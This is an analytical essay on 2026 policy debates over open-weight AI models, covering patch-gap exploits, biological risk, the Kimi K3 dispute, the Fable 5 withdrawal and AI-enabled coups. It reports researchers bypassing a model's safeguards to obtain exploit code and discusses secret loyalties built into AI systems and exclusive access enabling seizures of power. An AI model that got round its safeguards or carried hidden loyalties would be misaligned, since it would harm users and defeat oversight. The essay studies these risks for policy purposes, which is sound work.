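Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this danger with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its code before users receive them in an update. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that the model worked autonomously and that Firefox has more than 200 million users. The test was controlled and harmed no users.

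How long users are vulnerable depends on how quickly both attackers and developers work. Suppose an update reaches users 14 days after the fix becomes public, and an attacker needs 10 days to work out an attack from the fix. Users are vulnerable for 4 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to 1 day, that period grows to 13 days. If developers also cut delivery time to 3 days, it falls to 2 days, which is shorter than before either side had AI.

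Wide access may therefore help a browser company that can update its users quickly, and harm a hospital or factory with machines it considers too risky to switch off for an update. A factory could download the same model as its attackers and learn what was wrong with its equipment without being able to fix it. Such organisations benefit most from the five or six months by which open models lag behind closed ones, but that is not much time to replace old equipment. AISI endorses the UK cyber security centre's recommendation to invest in basic protections and use AI in defence.

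Defenders are in a weaker position in biology because it has no equivalent of an automatic software update. A vaccine takes months or years to develop, test and manufacture, and then people have to receive it. Giving everyone the same model would not shorten most of those steps, although it might speed up some of the research.

Biologists benefit from language models, and now report using them almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Bogaart and colleagues. But they mostly use them for reviewing literature, writing and coding, which need little knowledge of how to cause harm. Filtering out that knowledge should therefore affect most of them very little, as the tests of unrelated abilities in *Deep Ignorance* suggest. In cybersecurity, the same filtering takes useful skills away from defenders as well as attackers.

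There is limited evidence on how much open models would help someone attempt biological harm. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. This difference in safeguards is worrying, but an answer doesn't give someone the materials and laboratory skill to act on it. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss came closer to measuring the danger, but it also relied on written tasks, and newer models have since overtaken gpt-oss.

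Developers therefore have a stronger reason to filter biological data than cyber data, and to do so from the start of training. If tests after release show that an open model contains too much information about biological threats, the developer can only leave that information out of its next model.

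## The July 2026 dispute in Washington over open-weight models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a dispute in Washington over whether American businesses should use Chinese open-weight models. Some officials wanted to restrict the models. More than 250 companies and other organisations eventually signed a letter defending open weights, including OpenAI and Google, whose own best models are closed. Anthropic declined to sign but said it did not want a ban. By early December the government had not banned the models, but it had ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and had tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to chips abroad.

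### Kimi K3 and the proposed curbs

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Feng, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, 2026), so the dispute began before anyone could download them.

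On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts to restrict Chinese models. According to its unnamed sources, officials had considered four measures in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could have put Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that US companies may not supply without a licence.
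- Security agencies could have published a warning that discouraged companies from using the models.
- An executive order could have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce could have used its powers over supply chains, and it circulated draft rules for doing so.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left. One source did not expect a formal ban and predicted, fairly accurately, "slower and more durable" pressure through procurement rules, threats of listing and public campaigns.

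Z.ai, also called Zhipu, is already on the Entity List, yet Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate a breach in 2026. This suggests that listing a developer doesn't effectively cut Americans off from its models, as Axios' sources thought it would. A listing can deter companies from using a supplier, but it doesn't remove weights already on the internet.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. He also said Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia GB300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Both men left room for other open models. Kratsios called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to the large-scale, covert kind, according to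 Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Even if the charge about Fable is true, Moonshot had only about 18 days of public access to Fable 5 before K3 came out. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. In that time a company could have collected a great many answers and fine-tuned a model on them, but it could hardly have built most of a 2.8-trillion-weight model that way. Moonshot may also have learned from Anthropic's older models, as Anthropic had alleged earlier in the year.

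### The industry letter

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, led the open letter of 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed that day, and that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories a few days later.

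The signatories argued that open weights lower prices by creating competition among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. Price records from 2026 support this argument only in part. Customers who switched to open models saved money, but developers of closed models may not have cut their prices in response.

Their argument about customers' control is easier to accept. A business that holds the weights can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model and move it elsewhere, so it doesn't lose what it has built when a supplier changes its terms. The Swiss canton that translates sensitive documents with Apertus is using this freedom.

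The signatories also warned that closed models can fail or be compromised in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Finally, they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They admitted that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

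The letter does not mention China, although the proposals that prompted it were aimed at Chinese models. A government could restrict Chinese models and leave American ones alone. In practice, though, restricting Chinese models is difficult to separate from restricting open models, because many of the best open models are Chinese, as Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

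Most of the signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to run them, Microsoft rents out computers, and many of the others build products that become cheaper when models do. OpenAI and Google had less obvious reasons to sign. Both depend on closed models (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026), and two days before the letter OpenAI was among the companies warning policymakers about powerful open weights (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). A company can believe both that open models are useful and that the strongest ones are dangerous. But signing a general letter also did OpenAI and Google little harm, and it spared them the criticism that Anthropic received.

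### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's statement separates two dangers. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the model has open weights, and that the worst model might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. The second danger is that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will behave badly on their own. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because developers cannot easily monitor or withdraw them. But he says that stopping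 American businesses from using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei proposed three other measures:

1. The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and close the routes by which Chinese companies get round the existing controls.
2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers achieve more with the chips they have.
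3. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and is heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars, so it would gain from rules that slowed open competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies but denied that this was ever the aim. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, had accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competition. An anonymous source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. The source didn't name the companies, so the claim doesn't directly contradict Amodei.

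Both sides said that open weights help competition and customers, and both wanted targeted action on unlawful distillation. They disagreed about evidence. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wanted tests before release. Amodei has the better argument on this point, because waiting for harm is reasonable when a maker can recall its product, but much worse when copies of a model will still exist after the harm is discovered.

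But an American test could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a model that failed it. The US government could only keep the weights from law-abiding businesses, which Amodei doesn't worry about. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's security concerns credible but noted that restricting access could favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

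### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Six weeks before the letter, a US government order was an unusually direct test of the argument about single points of failure. Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a few partners in defensive security, had fewer. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

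The order did not cover Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
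| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few security partners |
| 12 June | Switched off for all users | Switched off for all users |
| 26 June | Still off | Government approves its return to some US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Back at those organisations, with other partners waiting |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Access restored |

The signatories' argument holds up well in one respect. A single letter cut off every user of a leading model for 19 days, and customers could do nothing about it. Buying from a second American company as well would not have fully protected them, because that company was also subject to the US government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it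 to.

The damage was limited, however. Anthropic's other models kept working, and most customers could presumably switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor within hours. They lost only the newest model, which had been out for three days, so few had probably built much on it. A similar order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would have been far more serious.

An open-weight model would not have fully protected customers who rented it from an American hosting company, because the host would also have had to obey an order. Their main advantage would have been that they could move the same weights to a host in another country.

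The withdrawal also tests the opposing argument, that a closed model is safer because its owner can recall it. The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. While the model was off, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also makes the model refuse more harmless coding requests. Nobody could have switched off every copy of an open model or added such a filter to all of them.

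The usefulness of the power to recall a model depends on the judgement of whoever uses it, and it is doubtful whether this recall made anyone safer. According to Anthropic, every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, which no government could withdraw. The government has not published its order or its reasons. If Anthropic's account is right, Fable 5 added almost no risk on this point.

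There was also little law to guide that judgement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis for the order. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately send a company a letter saying that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one so broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the order extended technology-transfer rules to cover people who merely used a model.

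Constantin argued that Anthropic, in its June complaint, had made the letter's argument on its own behalf. That is only partly fair. Anthropic objected to the quality of the evidence and the lack of a transparent process, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a proper law. The signatories wanted models that nobody could switch off.

### What the government did by December

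The administration's first decision favoured open models. In early August it completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for security testing before release. Axios reported that the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The framework therefore provides for testing closed models, which their owners can still correct after release, but not open models, which nobody can recall.

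The government next turned to procurement. On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order was dated 24 July, coincidentally the same day as the industry letter. It exempts national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It does not affect private use, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

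The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Read literally, this wording would include Perplexity's R1 1776, which was made to remove DeepSeek's censorship. It would also be difficult to enforce, because a supplier may not know which model its own software was built on.

The distillation accusations became more formal that autumn but led to no penalties. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation. According to CyberScoop, it named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no developer on the Entity List over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile made distillation harder by technical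 means, such as stopping users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official thought it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. This matters for policy because a crackdown would hurt a company that relies mostly on distillation much more than one that uses it a little.

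In November the Commerce Department closed a gap in its chip controls that had let Chinese companies use restricted chips by renting them in other countries. Since 19 November, advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) described the change as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

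This rule is about chips, but it could reduce the supply of open models more than the DeepSeek order does. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such chips entirely. The delay would also affect American businesses that rely on Kimi. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was also considering export limits on AI technology, including open-weight models.

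Congress had not settled the matter. On 20 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees compared Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committees argued that models would be harder to find because anyone can rename and adapt them. They also cited reports that an attacker had used a DeepSeek model in breaches of several large South Korean banks. But they admitted that no American open-weight model could compete at the same price and performance, and their first group of recommendations was about building one.

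On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). By then the signatories had avoided the ban they feared, and Amodei had at least part of what he wanted on chips. Of his three proposed measures, mandatory testing had made the least progress and was the only one aimed directly at misuse of open models.

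### Openness and the race between developers

The arguments in July were mostly about the next year or two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a longer period in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. Later, when AI becomes powerful enough to give its owner an overwhelming advantage, he thought openness would make it less likely that one group monopolises that advantage. But it would also narrow the gap between competitors, which could leave the leader without time for safety work.

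Suppose the leading developer is eight months ahead and needs six months to make its next model safe. It can do the work and still be two months ahead. If openness has cut its lead to three months, the same work would put it three months behind. The leader might then skip the work, or do only half of it, even if everyone involved wanted to be careful.

This effect is smaller if the leader's nearest competitor is another closed company, because open models further back don't change the lead. Open models matter more if the closed companies agree to pause together. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on general ability in early December, so a joint pause much longer than that could let open developers catch up. But if those developers make much of their progress by distilling closed models, a pause would slow them too, since they would have nothing new to copy. The leaders may therefore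 lose less of their lead in a pause than the three-month gap suggests.

Bostrom was also writing about openness in science, source code and data, and open weights are only one part of this. Weights help a competitor adapt or study a model, but they don't show how to train a better one. Publishing research papers and training code may make the race between developers closer than releasing weights does, and nobody in the July dispute proposed restricting those. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods was probably good in both the short and the long term.

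### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the opposite danger, that a small group could use AI to seize a country. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work, so a small group that controlled it would need far fewer people.

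Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, including military ones. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. Those involved might run an AI company or a government.

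Nothing like this happened in June 2026, but the Fable 5 order shows how quickly exclusive access can arise. For two weeks no customer could use Mythos 5, and the government then decided which American organisations would get it back. Officials may have had good reasons for their choices, but the public could not check those reasons because the order was secret.

Open weights only partly reduce this danger. A group with the best closed model would still be some months ahead, which might be enough if AI were improving very fast. It would also have more computing power, and could run millions of copies while its opponents ran a few thousand. Open weights help more against secret loyalties, because independent researchers can examine the weights for them, as they have done for political censorship in Qwen. A carefully hidden loyalty would probably be harder to find than censorship, because researchers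 would not know which subject triggered it.

### What each policy would change

The policies proposed in 2026 move these risks in different directions.

| Policy | Main risk it lowers | Main risk it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Banning Chinese open models from US businesses | Dependence on Chinese suppliers | Dependence on a few American companies |
| Mandatory tests before release | Misuse of models that nobody can recall | Political control by whoever runs the tests |
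| Staged release | Misuse before defenders have prepared | Exclusive access for the first users |
| Shared access to closed models | Control by one company or official | Leaks and misuse by those who have access |
| Chip controls | A race too close for anyone to pause | Concentration among companies with chips |

A ban would make the least sense for someone who fears both misuse and concentration, because criminals would keep downloading the models while law-abiding businesses and researchers would have fewer alternatives to closed ones. It would make more sense for someone worried mainly about Chinese influence over American software, but even then, restricting the models' use in government and critical infrastructure would achieve much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks.

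Mandatory tests address misuse more directly, provided that testers try to remove an open model's safeguards first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The danger is that a government could fail models for political reasons, and this is more than theoretical in a country whose president has ordered agencies to buy only AI that is "neutral". Published standards and a right of appeal would help. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic proposed judging a method of bypassing safeguards by four criteria:

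- how much it adds to existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it allows
- how much skill it takes to use
- how easily others could find it.

A government that had to score the Amazon report in this way might have concluded that it did not justify a worldwide withdrawal.

Under staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own service and publishes the weights later if no serious problem appears. Meta did something similar with Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it published after about ten weeks. The delay gives defenders time to repair software and gives the developer a last chance to withhold the weights. It also slightly lengthens the leader's advantage, which helps safety work but is harmful if the leader has bad intentions. The policy depends on the developer eventually publishing the weights.

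Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent groups have the strongest capabilities, and shared access to closed models is the policy closest to this. Project Glasswing is an early example, but Anthropic chose the partners who received Mythos 5 for their work in computer security. A program meant to check seizures of power would need different partners, such as courts, legislatures and auditors, who could use the model to investigate the people in charge.

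Those members would also need access that the people in charge could not cancel. Access through Anthropic's service did not meet that requirement on 12 June. One option is to give a few such institutions their own copies of the weights, on secure machines, without publishing them. An order to the developer would not disable those copies. But each copy would be another target for thieves, and anyone who stole one could publish the weights.
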